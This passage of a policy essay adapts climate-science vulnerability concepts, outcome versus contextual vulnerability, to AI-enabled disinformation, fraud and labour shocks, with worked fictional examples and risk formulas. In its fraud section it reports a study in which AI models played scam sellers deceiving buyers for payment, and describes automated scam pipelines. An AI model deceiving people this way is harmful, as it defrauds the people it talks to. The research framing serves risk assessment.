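# Outcome and Contextual Vulnerability in Assessing Societies' Exposure to AI-Enabled Harms

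## What hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean, and which AI-enabled harms are at issue

Vulnerability assessment means finding out who would lose most from a harmful event and why, ideally before it happens. Disaster planners and climate researchers do this for floods, droughts and heatwaves. People who work on AI policy have begun to borrow their methods because AI systems now contribute to harms that can affect a whole society, such as disinformation, fraud and job losses.

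Suppose a government, or a company about to release a new AI model, wants to know where such harm will be worst. It can start from the hazard and ask what the model can do, who might misuse it, how much damage would follow and how much of that damage people could repair. Or it can start from the society and ask which people and institutions are already poorly placed to cope with harm. Climate researchers use the term "outcome vulnerability" for what the first approach measures and "contextual vulnerability" for what the second measures.

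AI developers have mostly started from the hazard. Before releasing a model, they run capability evaluations, which test whether it can, for example, help someone carry out a cyber attack. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, argue that these tests have limited power to predict risk, because harm also depends on how people deploy a model, on what scale, and in what kind of society. They borrow the phrase "context gap" from Weidinger and colleagues, who found in 2023 that evaluations of a system's wider social effects were rare. They propose assessing the country as well as the model. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the scheme to AI companies, and looks at what a firm adds to a society's defences against AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The argument for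 assessing the society is hard to dispute in principle, but it is much less clear whether anyone can measure a society well enough to act on the result.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate science for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and the IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. An icy pavement can illustrate the terms.

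A hazard is an event or trend that may cause harm, which here is the ice. The definition in the IPCC's *Annex II Glossary* (2022) covers only physical events and trends, so applying the term to a campaign of AI-written scam messages broadens it. This causes few problems as long as the definition still includes the potential for harm. In the IPCC's guidance for its own authors, *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2020), Reisinger, Howden and colleagues point out that calling something a hazard already involves a judgement about its consequences. Climate scientists who only want to describe a change in rainfall can use the neutral term "climatic impact-driver". A similar distinction is useful with AI. A model's ability to write fluent Polish is a capability, and it becomes part of a hazard only when somebody could use it to hurt people who read Polish.

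Exposure is the presence of people, livelihoods or assets where the hazard can reach them. Everyone who walks down an icy street is exposed, but someone who stays indoors is not, even if they are frail.

Sensitivity is how much harm a given amount of exposure does. The fall that bruises a child breaks an eighty-year-old's hip.

Coping capacity covers the skills and resources that get people through the short to medium term, such as a neighbour who can drive them to the hospital. Adaptive capacity is the ability to adjust so that later hazards do less harm, such as a town's ability to fund a gritting lorry before next winter.

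Vulnerability is the propensity to be adversely affected. In the IPCC's definition, it includes both sensitivity and a lack of capacity to cope and adapt. An eighty-year-old who lives alone on a street that the town never grits is vulnerable to ice even in summer, when there is none.

Resilience is the capacity to cope with a disturbance, reorganising if necessary, while keeping essential functions going. If the woman with the broken hip used to collect her grandchildren from school, a resilient family finds another way to get them home.

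Gandhi and colleagues define vulnerability more narrowly than the IPCC does, as only the structural and background conditions that predispose a society to harm. They treat coping capacity and adaptive capacity as separate categories. A weak ambulance service would be part of vulnerability under the IPCC's definition but a shortage of coping capacity under theirs. They concede that the categories overlap. To avoid this, they considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would result if a society made no meaningful response, but decided that this definition was precise but too hard to put into practice. The IPCC's broader definition is the better default because it lets one call a place vulnerable without first deciding which category the reason belongs to.

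Assessors cannot observe vulnerability directly, so they use indicators and indices. An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for something unobservable. For example, tax revenue as a share of GDP can stand in for state capacity. An index combines several indicators, weighted or unweighted, into a single score.

### How the IPCC combines them into risk

The IPCC's current concept of risk dates from its Sixth Assessment, which defines risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems". The Seventh is still some way off, since the IPCC (2026) sent the first draft of one part out for expert review only in August 2026. The IPCC's *Point of Departure and Key Concepts* attributes the risk of climate impacts to interactions among hazards, exposure and vulnerability, "and also responses".

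Removing any of the first three also removes the risk of a broken hip. Reisinger and colleagues therefore tell authors not to write "flood risk" when they mean only that floods will become more frequent or more intense. They also ask authors to say when a study holds exposure or vulnerability constant, because social and economic change can determine even whether risk rises or falls. Much the same warning applies to AI. If the number of scam messages doubled in a year but banks became much better at stopping payments, the risk of losing money to these scams could fall, and anyone who counted only messages would wrongly conclude that it had risen.

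Under this definition, assessors need not quantify these elements, but they should give some account of the uncertainty in each. The IPCC also does not expect the effects of several hazards occurring together to simply add up, because some cancel out and others make each other worse.

The IPCC's 2012 report on extreme events and its 2014 Fifth Assessment used a scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The IPCC describes the role of responses in modifying all three as a new emphasis of its Sixth Assessment. On an icy street, for example, grit reduces the hazard by melting the ice, a barrier reduces exposure by keeping people off the street, and a handrail reduces vulnerability by making a fall less likely for those who still use it.

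A response can also create its own risks, because it may fail or do damage elsewhere. Reisinger and colleagues note that the framework of hazard, exposure and vulnerability does not generally apply to these risks, since the original hazard may play no direct part in them. AI policy will create many risks of this kind. A bank that delays unusual transfers to stop scams will delay some honest ones, and a government that orders platforms to remove false stories may cause them to remove true ones. Either measure can harm people who have never encountered a scam or propaganda.

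### Three harms, and what AI changes in each

The IPCC generally assesses the additional risk from climate change rather than the total risk from all causes. AI-enabled harm should be assessed the same way, because people lied, stole and lost their jobs before language models existed. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, after adjusting for unreported losses. That figure covers all fraud and doesn't show how much AI added.

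AI-enabled disinformation is the use of AI systems to spread falsehoods on a large scale in order to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts surveillance and automated censorship in the same category, though they work differently. States have long run disinformation campaigns, but according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), these were limited because writing by hand was slow and expensive, requiring large budgets and many staff. Current models produce persuasive posts in dozens of languages at very little cost. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) describes how a model can also word the same message in many different ways, which weakens filters that look for exact copies. It can also pose as many ordinary users who comment and ask leading questions, making a fringe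 opinion look common.

By autumn 2026, real cases were easy to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that between them used false-front journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages. In the same month, EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a bulletin from a network of European fact-checkers, listed the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe. One consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another, about Ukrainians forcibly taken to the front, included AI-generated material.

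More and better output does not necessarily cause more harm. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. *InfoOps Bench* expresses more confidence in such an effect, citing experiments in which AI-written content shifted people's attitudes. The two positions are compatible because participants in an experiment are given the content to read, whereas a campaign has to reach its readers first.

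AI-enabled fraud is the use of AI systems to trick people or organisations out of money. Labour used to limit this harm too, because a scam that brings in a few dollars at a time is profitable only at scale, which meant hiring people to talk to the victims. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests how far that limit still holds. The researchers told ten ordinary, unmodified AI models to play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which an item is free and the buyer pays only for delivery. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, 1,200 in all, and the same model also played the buyer. Both sides of all the conversations together cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents for each payment the seller obtained. The seller recognised that it was taking part in a scam in 472 conversations, and the buyer kept the money in 339 of those, so recognition often stopped the scam,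 but far from always. The cost is a more robust result than the success rate, which could be quite different with human buyers because they are not copies of the seller.

The quality and speed of scams have also changed. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) traces a move from single phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, to automated pipelines that look up facts about the victim, imitate a person and keep a conversation going across several channels. Scammers can also fake a voice or a face during a live call, as *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* notes. Exposure is close to universal in the United States, according to CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*, a report on a survey by the non-profit Consumer Reports. Encountering a scam counts as exposure, though most encounters presumably cause no loss.

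A labour shock from AI is a fall in jobs or pay, in some occupation or region, that comes faster than the people affected can move to other work. It happens when employers give software the tasks that they used to pay people to do. Software that lets scammers hold conversations without paying people can do the same for call centres, and firms that used to hire translators can get the same cheap copy in dozens of languages that propagandists do. The techniques are shared, and *Your Token Is Gone* traces the scammers' agents to methods that researchers developed for legitimate problem solving. Speed may matter more than cost. A factory has to order and install a new machine, while a better model can reach every customer of its developer within days, so many employers may make the same decision in the same year. The number of jobs lost also depends on demand, since work that becomes cheaper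 can find more buyers.

### Harms with and without an attacker

Unlike a labour shock, disinformation and fraud have an attacker, and this is where the analogy with climate is weakest. Ice forms wherever the ground is cold and wet, but a scammer looks for people who will pay. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes an arms race in which defenders send out AI agents that pose as victims to waste scammers' time and gather evidence, while scammers use their own agents to screen out the impostors. A weakness can therefore attract the hazard, and a defence that works this year can change next year's hazard. The IPCC's scheme allows for such interactions, although rainfall forecasters seldom have to consider them.

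Attackers also choose when to act. When student protests broke out in France in late September 2026, EDMO recorded that foreign and domestic actors immediately presented them as proof that the French state had fallen. They could have done this without AI, but AI makes it easier to spread such a claim in many languages the same day.

A labour shock is the combined side effect of separate, lawful decisions by thousands of employers, so there is nobody to deter or arrest. In this respect it is more like a climate trend than a scam is. It also has beneficiaries, such as employers who save money and customers who pay less. When a change has both good and bad consequences, Reisinger and colleagues ask IPCC authors to state for whom it is adverse before calling it a risk. The answer is obvious for fraud, but for labour shocks an assessor has to decide whose losses to count and whether to set anyone's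 gains against them.

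## Outcome and contextual vulnerability: two definitions and their history

A person can be vulnerable in the contextual sense but not in the outcome sense. Suppose phone scammers take £1,000 from each of two pensioners who live alone and have nobody to ask about a strange call. One gets a refund from her bank within a week, and the other never does. Both were vulnerable in the contextual sense, which is based on their circumstances before the call, but only the one without a refund was vulnerable in the outcome sense, which is based on the harm that remains.

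### The two definitions

The *Glossary* of the IPCC's Working Group II report on impacts and adaptation (Agard, Schipper and colleagues, 2014) gives each sense its own entry. It describes outcome vulnerability, or end-point vulnerability, as the last step in a chain of analyses. The analyst projects future emissions, turns them into climate scenarios, studies the physical and biological impacts, and then looks for ways to adapt. The "residual consequences that remain after adaptation has taken place" define the level of vulnerability.

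Outcome vulnerability is therefore the damage that remains after adaptation. If a drought would cut a district's harvest by 40%, and hardier seed would save three quarters of that loss, the outcome vulnerability is a 10% cut. The IPCC's *Advances in vulnerability assessment* (2007) separates residual vulnerability from vulnerability without any adaptation or mitigation, so two studies of this district could honestly report 10% and 40%. The 10% figure also depends on how many farmers the analyst expects to plant the hardier seed.

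Contextual vulnerability, or starting-point vulnerability, is "a present inability to cope with external pressures or changes". A changing climate is only one example. The *Glossary* describes this inability as a characteristic of social and ecological systems that many factors and processes produce. It can be measured without a forecast or a subtraction.

This broad definition doesn't specify what people are vulnerable to. Brooks (2003), in *Vulnerability, risk and adaptation*, holds that the term is meaningful only for a specified system and specified hazards. This is a good objection to any all-purpose score, because the same large savings that let a retired couple rebuild after a flood also make them attractive to scammers. Assessors of contextual vulnerability can meet the objection by naming the pressures in advance, without having to predict their timing or strength.

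### Where the distinction came from

The terms "end point" and "starting point" come from Kelly and Adger (2000), in *Theory and practice in assessing vulnerability to climate change and facilitating adaptation*. The IPCC's description of the chain of analyses follows their wording closely, but Kelly and Adger preferred a different approach. They defined vulnerability in terms of people's capacity to cope with, recover from or adapt to any outside stress on their livelihoods and well-being. They compared it to the state of a wounded soldier, whose existing wound puts him in danger whatever the next attack is.

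In *What's in a word?*, a working paper from the Oslo climate research centre CICERO, O'Brien, Eriksen and colleagues (2004) traced the two senses to different research purposes. The end-point sense came from attempts to find out whether climate change would cost more than cutting emissions, which requires a net figure in money, crop yields or deaths. The starting-point sense came from research on poverty and food, including Amartya Sen's work on entitlements (people's ability to obtain food and other resources). Those researchers wanted to know who was vulnerable and why.

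Both senses were also used in climate diplomacy. According to *Insights intended to improve adaptation planning and reduce vulnerability* (2024), outcome assessments helped governments judge what counted as "dangerous" interference with the climate, which the UN climate convention commits them to avoid. Contextual assessments helped with developed countries' commitment to help particularly vulnerable developing countries pay for adaptation. Early negotiators had little interest in adaptation, because supporting it meant admitting that emission cuts would not be enough.

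The names "outcome" and "contextual" come from O'Brien, Eriksen and colleagues (2007), in *Why different interpretations of vulnerability matter in climate change discourses*. They linked outcome vulnerability to a scientific framing of climate change and contextual vulnerability to a human-security framing. They also found that studies seldom specified which sense they meant. The same distinction sometimes goes by other names, such as top-down and bottom-up, or biophysical and social.

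### Does capacity determine vulnerability, or the reverse?

For O'Brien and colleagues, the most important difference between the two senses is whether adaptive capacity determines vulnerability or the reverse. If vulnerability is an end point, meaning the harm left over after adaptation, adaptive capacity determines it, so a country that can build dams and breed new crops will be less vulnerable. If vulnerability is a starting point, it determines adaptive capacity, because people who are poor, ill or politically ignored have little room to adjust.

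Much of this reversal comes from how the two groups use words. Suppose a farmer cannot afford a pump, so she cannot irrigate and loses her maize in a drought. Outcome researchers use "vulnerability" for the lost maize, while contextual researchers use it for the poverty that came before. "Adaptive capacity" also differs in meaning. In outcome research, it is usually the ability to take up particular technologies in future, and in contextual research it is the present ability to cope with stress and make a living. Because both terms differ, the two groups can disagree about whether adaptive capacity determines vulnerability or the reverse, while agreeing on what happened to the farmer and why.

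The remaining disagreement is about where to look for explanations and remedies. The outcome researcher will probably want to know what a pump costs, while the contextual researcher will ask why the farmer has no money, and may discover that a subsidy for pumps would go mainly to her richer neighbours. O'Brien and colleagues warn that treating adaptive capacity as simply the inverse of vulnerability can hide the causes of vulnerability and the difference between present and future capacity. The mistake is easy to make because poverty is a cause of vulnerability in one sense and a shortage of adaptive capacity in the other.

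### The diagnostic tool and its case study

Researchers rarely say which sense of vulnerability they mean, so O'Brien and colleagues offered a diagnostic tool. It can be used to check four features of a study: its research question, starting point, methods, and policy recommendations. In climate change research, these typically differ between the two senses as follows.

| Question about the study | Outcome vulnerability | Contextual vulnerability |
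| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it ask? | How big is the climate problem, and would cutting emissions cost less? | Who is vulnerable, why, and how can they become less so? |
| Where does it begin? | Future emissions and climate scenarios | Present livelihoods, institutions and politics |
| What methods does it use? | Simulations and models that join climate to the economy | Household surveys, case studies and locally chosen indicators |
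| Which policies does it recommend? | Emission cuts, sea walls, irrigation, drought-tolerant seed | Poverty reduction, more varied livelihoods, stronger collective action |

The case study was Mozambique, which O'Brien and colleagues had already discussed in a 2004 working paper. That paper contrasts the Mozambican environment ministry's draft national assessment from 2000 with fieldwork by Eriksen and Silva in two villages.

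The ministry's assessment follows the outcome definition on all four questions. The ministry asked what a doubling of carbon dioxide would do to Mozambique by 2075, starting from scenarios of 1.8–3.1°C of warming and 2–9% less rain. A detailed analysis of Chokwe, a relatively dry farming district in the south, projected that maize yields would fall by 5–70%. That range is too wide to plan with, since a 5% fall is an ordinary bad year and a 70% fall could mean famine. The ministry's proposals included sea walls, dams, irrigation channels, new crops and mechanised farming with more fertiliser. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that Mozambique, with a GDP of about $200 per person, could carry out many of them.

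Eriksen and Silva asked instead why some households had suffered more than others in the floods of 2000, which killed 700 people, and in the drought of 2001–2003. They began with how people made a living. The village of Massavasse, in Chokwe, had irrigation, while most farmers in Matidze, in the neighbouring district, relied on rain. After the floods, the government and aid agencies helped irrigated villages in Chokwe to rebuild, but most villages in Matidze's district got no such help. Farmers there did not get replacements for their lost tools, which hurt several harvests in a row. The small irrigation schemes that could have fed them during the drought had almost disappeared.

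Markets widened the gap. Some commercial farmers in Massavasse had pumps and transport, so they kept growing vegetables through the drought and sold them in the towns at higher prices. Small farmers in Matidze turned to making charcoal and growing sweet potato leaves in the river bed, but so many neighbours did the same that they earned very little. Other pressures had little to do with the weather. HIV/AIDS had weakened many households' ability to work, and restrictions on migration to South Africa had cut off a source of income.

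These findings point to different policies, such as redirecting aid to neglected villages and helping dryland farmers sell what they produce. They also cast doubt on some of the ministry's proposals, because earlier technical programmes had mostly helped farmers who could already afford to invest. More irrigation could therefore leave villages like Matidze further behind. A study of two villages cannot show how common this is across Mozambique, but a national projection of maize yields would not have revealed it.

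Norway, the other country in the 2004 paper, shows that the difference matters in rich countries too. With a GDP of almost $37,000 per person and near-universal literacy, it looked well able to adapt, so an end-point reading gave little cause for concern. But some rural municipalities had ageing populations and shrinking tax bases. People also did not always use the capacity they had. Most of the damage from a storm in 1992 would not have happened if builders had followed existing regulations. An assessment of a country's defences against fraud should likewise check whether banks and police apply the rules, because counting the rules will not show this.

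### Using the tool on another subject

In *Perspectives on contextual vulnerability in discourses of climate conflict*, Okpara, Stringer and Dougill (2016) adapted the tool to research on whether climate change causes violence. Their work is a useful precedent for studying AI-enabled harms because conflict, like fraud and disinformation, involves people who decide to hurt others.

They kept the four kinds of clue but changed the contents. A study would count as using the outcome sense if it simulated future conflict under climate scenarios and recommended emission cuts or limits on the arms trade, and the contextual sense if it surveyed households and recommended direct aid or local conflict resolution. They then applied the tool to 34 peer-reviewed articles from 2007 to 2015 and sorted the articles into three groups.

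The first group treats climate as a direct cause of violence, for example by linking hotter years to more civil war. These articles rarely explain what they mean by vulnerability, but their emphasis on physical conditions suggests the outcome sense. The second group holds that climate contributes to conflict through poverty, weak government and similar conditions, which fits the contextual sense. The third group doubts that climate matters much and attributes conflict to social and political structures. Okpara and colleagues read this third group as contextual too, although they report that it ignores the concept of vulnerability.

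That last classification shows the tool's main weakness: its users can assign a meaning to authors who never had one in mind. Okpara and colleagues also excluded articles with mixed or unclear positions, so their sample was tidier than the literature. They concluded that the contextual sense suits research on conflict better, but they did not discard the outcome sense. If the climate changes enough, knowledge of present conditions may no longer explain future conflicts, and outcome assessments could then help. This reservation applies more strongly to AI, which is changing much faster than the climate.

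The precedent shows that the tool can sort studies on a new subject, but not that either kind of study predicts harm there. In the case of AI, the society-level assessment that Gandhi and colleagues propose would fall near the contextual end, since it begins with a country's existing conditions. The capability evaluations they criticise fit neither category. They begin with the hazard, as outcome studies do, but stop before estimating the damage or subtracting what people could repair.

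### How the IPCC's own usage changed

The IPCC has changed its general definition of vulnerability over the same period. Its 2001 assessment defined vulnerability as a function of the climate variation a system is exposed to, the system's sensitivity, and its adaptive capacity. The IPCC repeated this definition in 2007 but acknowledged that researchers had challenged it, partly because they wanted it to cover social vulnerability.

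People who build indices often turned the definition into a sum:

Vulnerability = exposure + sensitivity − adaptive capacity

Suppose a rich port scores 9 for exposure, 3 for sensitivity and 8 for adaptive capacity, while a poor inland village scores 2, 5 and 3. Adding exposure to sensitivity and subtracting adaptive capacity gives both places a 4, although the port's problem is the sea and the village can barely cope with any hazard. Without exposure, the port scores −5 and the village 2, a difference that the combined score hides and a contextual assessment is meant to find.

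The IPCC removed exposure from its definition of vulnerability in its 2012 report on extreme events and kept it out in 2014. The fisheries commission WCPFC follows the newer definition. In its framework, climate risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, and vulnerability depends only on sensitivity and adaptive capacity.

This change brought the general definition closer to the contextual sense, since a propensity to suffer harm exists before any harm occurs. Outcome vulnerability now fits the definition less well, because the harm that remains after a flood depends on the flood and on who was in its way, and the IPCC now keeps both separate from vulnerability. In the current scheme, outcome vulnerability looks more like the impact that remains after adaptation. The Potsdam climate institute PIK goes further and equates it with the impacts on each sector, although it still tells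 readers to check which definition a study uses.

The IPCC's 2014 *Glossary* had separate entries for outcome and contextual vulnerability, and its general entry for vulnerability, which gave a new definition, cross-referenced both. The 2022 glossary keeps the general definition but appears to have no entry for either sense.

Kelly and Adger drew this distinction, O'Brien and colleagues developed and named it, and the IPCC recorded it in 2014, citing both. The IPCC's account of risk does not depend on it, so it is misleading to call it "the IPCC distinction". A paper on AI policy can cite the 2014 definitions, but it should not present them as the IPCC's current framework. It should also state whether it counts exposure as part of vulnerability, because readers familiar with the 2007 reports will assume the opposite of those familiar with the 2022 reports.

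### Whether the two can be merged

In 2004, O'Brien and colleagues called the two interpretations "competing". By 2007, they saw them as complementary but still argued that the two "cannot be integrated into one common framework", because they belong to different discourses and differ fundamentally on what vulnerability is and what causes it. They also observed that the human-security framing was much less visible in formal international debates. Given that imbalance, a merger would probably have favoured the scientific framing.

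Others wanted more integration. The IPCC wrote in 2007 that frameworks should be able to combine the social and biophysical dimensions of vulnerability. Matidze's losses in Mozambique, for example, came from both drought and neglect, so a study that leaves out either will explain them badly. Adger (2006) saw a "converging research agenda", to which work on the resilience of linked social and ecological systems could contribute. *Insights intended to improve adaptation planning and reduce vulnerability* credits the IPCC's 2014 assessment and the UN's Sendai Framework for disaster risk reduction with making it easier to bring hazard-based research into adaptation planning.

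These positions are partly compatible, because evidence from the two approaches is easier to combine than their definitions. An analyst can use a survey of Matidze to make a projection of its maize losses more realistic, and can use climate scenarios to decide which villages to survey. But adding the two vulnerabilities together is a mistake. Outcome vulnerability, the harm left after adaptation, already reflects how well people cope, so a separate score for their inability to cope would count the same weakness twice.

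O'Brien and colleagues are right that an important question can still be lost once the survey becomes an input to a climate model. Researchers will estimate how much poverty worsens the effects of drought, but they will no longer ask whether drought is the villagers' main problem. The equivalent risk with AI is that researchers studying how job losses from automation hurt a town may never discover that its main employer was closing anyway.

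### The missing question of power

Critics also argue that the IPCC's definition misses asymmetries of power. They draw on the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, who distinguish several sources of vulnerability. Some vulnerability, such as the need for food and sleep, is inherent in being human. Some is situational and depends on where and how a person lives. The philosophers call situational vulnerability "pathogenic" when it arises from unequal relationships or from institutions, including those meant to help, as when an aid loan traps a country in debt. The critics argue that the IPCC's terms "sensitivity", "coping" and "adaptation" all describe people's relation to climate events and leave out the power that some people have over others in responding to them.

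The criticism is fair, but the gap is smaller than it first appears. Under the IPCC's definition, an assessor can still find that people lack the capacity to cope because someone more powerful has taken their land. The 2014 *Glossary* also defines maladaptation, which covers actions that increase vulnerability. But these definitions don't prompt assessors to ask who benefits and who decides. O'Brien and colleagues had put marginalisation and inequality at the centre of the starting-point approach in 2004, but the IPCC's short entry on contextual vulnerability refers only to "multiple factors and processes".

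The omission can have practical consequences. *Insights intended to improve adaptation planning and reduce vulnerability* reports that an irrigation project in the Ecuadorian community of Victoria del Portete ended up helping only those who could afford to replace broken pipes. An assessor who counted only the new pipes would have recorded an increase in adaptive capacity.

Power also affects the assessments themselves. Using a study of tsunami risk in Portugal, Pronk, Maat and Crane (2017), in *Vulnerability assessments as a political creation*, argue that politics filters both the research procedures and the presentation of results. An AI company that assesses a society's vulnerability to its own products has an obvious interest in a favourable result, and it can bias either kind of assessment. It can make the remaining harm look small in an outcome assessment by assuming that the society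 will adapt well, or use a contextual assessment to attribute the harm to institutions that were already weak before it released its model.

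## Assessing from the hazard forward: how an outcome assessment works

To estimate outcome vulnerability, an assessor describes one hazard, traces its effects on a population, adds up the losses, and subtracts those that people recover or learn to avoid. Finding the numbers is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

### The steps and the formula

The assessor begins with a hazard scenario, which should specify who does what to whom, with which tools and over what period. "AI-enabled fraud" is too vague, but "Next year, criminals use cloned voices to phone adults in this country and pose as relatives in trouble" is specific enough that the assessor can at least ask how many people will get such a call.

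The assessor then estimates exposure, which is how many people the hazard reaches, and sensitivity, which combines the share of those people who suffer harm with how much each of them loses. Multiplying these estimates gives the gross harm. The assessor then subtracts recovery, such as refunds, and adaptation, which is the harm people avoid by changing something in response. For example, banks might start to delay large payments to new accounts.

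Residual harm = (population × share reached × share harmed × loss per case) − recovery − adaptation

Assessors can easily count adaptation twice. If the share harmed comes from a survey of people whose banks delay such payments, the estimate already reflects the benefit of the delays, and the assessor should not subtract it again.

For a labour shock, the population is the workforce, the loss is missed pay, and recovery includes unemployment benefit and wages from a new job. These categories fit disinformation less well. Someone who misses an election because of a false story about its date has lost a vote and cannot get it back. An assessor can count lost votes, but cannot add them to stolen money without deciding what a vote is worth.

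### An example with two invented countries

Suppose countries A and B each have 10 million adults and the same scam campaign targets both. The figures are fictional, and adaptation is zero throughout. The last column repeats the calculation for B with a campaign that reaches as many people there as in A.

| | A | B | B with wider reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
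| Share reached | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Share deceived, of those reached | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Victims | 90,000 | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| Loss per victim | $1,000 | $300 | $300 |
| Gross harm | $90 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| Share refunded | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual harm | $36 million | $27 million | $81 million |

At first, A is worse off by $9 million. But B may have been lucky that the campaign reached so few people there. Perhaps the scammers had nobody who could write in B's language, and a better AI model then removed that obstacle. With the same reach in both countries, B's residual harm is more than twice A's.

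B's people and banks are the same in both columns. Residual harm in B is $9 per person reached in both, compared with $4 in A, and B's total exceeds A's once the campaign reaches more than 40% of B's adults. A government that wants to know how much last year's campaign cost should look at the totals. A government preparing for next year's campaign should probably pay more attention to the $9 figure, which is also closer to what the IPCC now means by vulnerability because it excludes exposure.

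The totals also depend on whose losses count. A's banks refund $54 million, but the scammers keep that money, so the banks bear the loss and may eventually pass it on to their customers through higher fees. A as a whole loses $90 million, which is more than B loses even with the wider reach, so the ranking reverses again.

Comparing losses in dollars can also be misleading. If a typical adult earns $40,000 a year in A and $3,000 in B, the average victim loses about four days' income in A, after refunds, and more than five weeks' in B.

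### How much of the harm AI adds

A's $36 million is the residual harm from the whole campaign. If the scammers had reached only 30% of A's adults without AI, and everything else had stayed the same, the residual harm would have been $12 million. In that case, AI added $24 million.

Researchers who model AI-enabled cyber attacks build this comparison into their formulas. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from each type of attack as

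E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and sum it over all types of attack. AI can increase any of the three factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar division: AI can allow more attacks, make each more likely to succeed, or bring larger and better-defended victims within range.

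Nobody can observe the world without AI, so the baseline is also an estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method for producing it. They choose representative scenarios and break each into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes, the steps that must succeed, and the damage. They estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying heavily on historical rates and case studies. They then pick indicators of what AI models can do, usually benchmark scores, and ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, they run many simulations to combine the experts' ranges into a range for the total.

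A range reflects the uncertainty much better than a single figure. In the fictional example, suppose the share deceived and the loss per victim could each be half or double the estimate. A's residual harm could then be from $9 million to $144 million, and B's, with the narrower reach, from about $7 million to $108 million, so either country could be worse off.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and spotting a wrong number is easier than supplying the right one. Their best argument for using numbers is that numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, the model clearly needs revising. Murray and colleagues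 intend the method for risks including cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, but do not claim that it works for labour-market disruption, where effects build on one another over time.

Both groups focus on what AI gives the attacker. The society enters the formula only implicitly, through P and h, which depend on factors such as whether staff recognise a fake email and whether a hospital keeps backups. Two countries with very different defences would therefore get the same estimate unless someone worked out P and h for each. Gandhi and colleagues' framework, which assesses the society itself, could help with that.

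### Measures that reduce each term, and harms without a price

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reasoned from the hazard forward before most of this modelling existed. In their causal chain, somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it in a potentially harmful way. An initial harm may follow, such as a criminal getting into a company's files, and then a wider impact, such as the sale of weapon designs to a hostile state. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They compare this to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

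Their three kinds of adaptation correspond roughly to terms in the formula. Avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or costly, so fewer people encounter it. Defence reduces the share of those people who are harmed, and remedy increases recovery. In their election example, someone uses AI to make fake media, voters come to believe false things, and the result no longer reflects what voters want. Social media platforms could avoid some of this by requiring proof that account holders are human, and labels on AI-generated content could defend the voters who see it. The remedy, in extreme cases, is to hold the election again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons.

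Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims about how likely the harms are or how well the measures work. An assessor still has to supply every number. But separating initial harm from impact is useful because it allows for full recovery. They point out that a worker who loses a job to AI and receives more in compensation than the job paid is better off, at least financially. The residual harm is then negative, although the worker may not feel better off.

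Some harms, such as violations of the rights to privacy and equality, have no price. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) apply the IPCC's risk model to such rights in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into levels of risk largely by intended use, and they worry that this decides the outcome in advance and leaves too little room for circumstances. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk.

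Ferrigno and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The hazards are an opaque model and poor or misused training data. Legal principles, including equality and the right to a defence, are exposed to these hazards. Defendants can be vulnerable because of their ethnicity, poverty or lack of education. The response is the governance measures that counter the hazards. The hazards and the response determine how likely harm is. Its severity depends on how intense the hazard is, what is exposed, and how vulnerable people are. The assessor then weighs the risk against the system's benefits.

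This works as a checklist, but it does not allow the last step of an outcome assessment, because the loss of a fair trial cannot be partly refunded. Listing ethnicity as a vulnerability also does not explain why members of one ethnic group get worse predictions. O'Brien and colleagues would presumably ask why, and part of the answer may be how the police and courts treated that group when they produced the training data.

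### What 272 experts can and cannot tell an assessor

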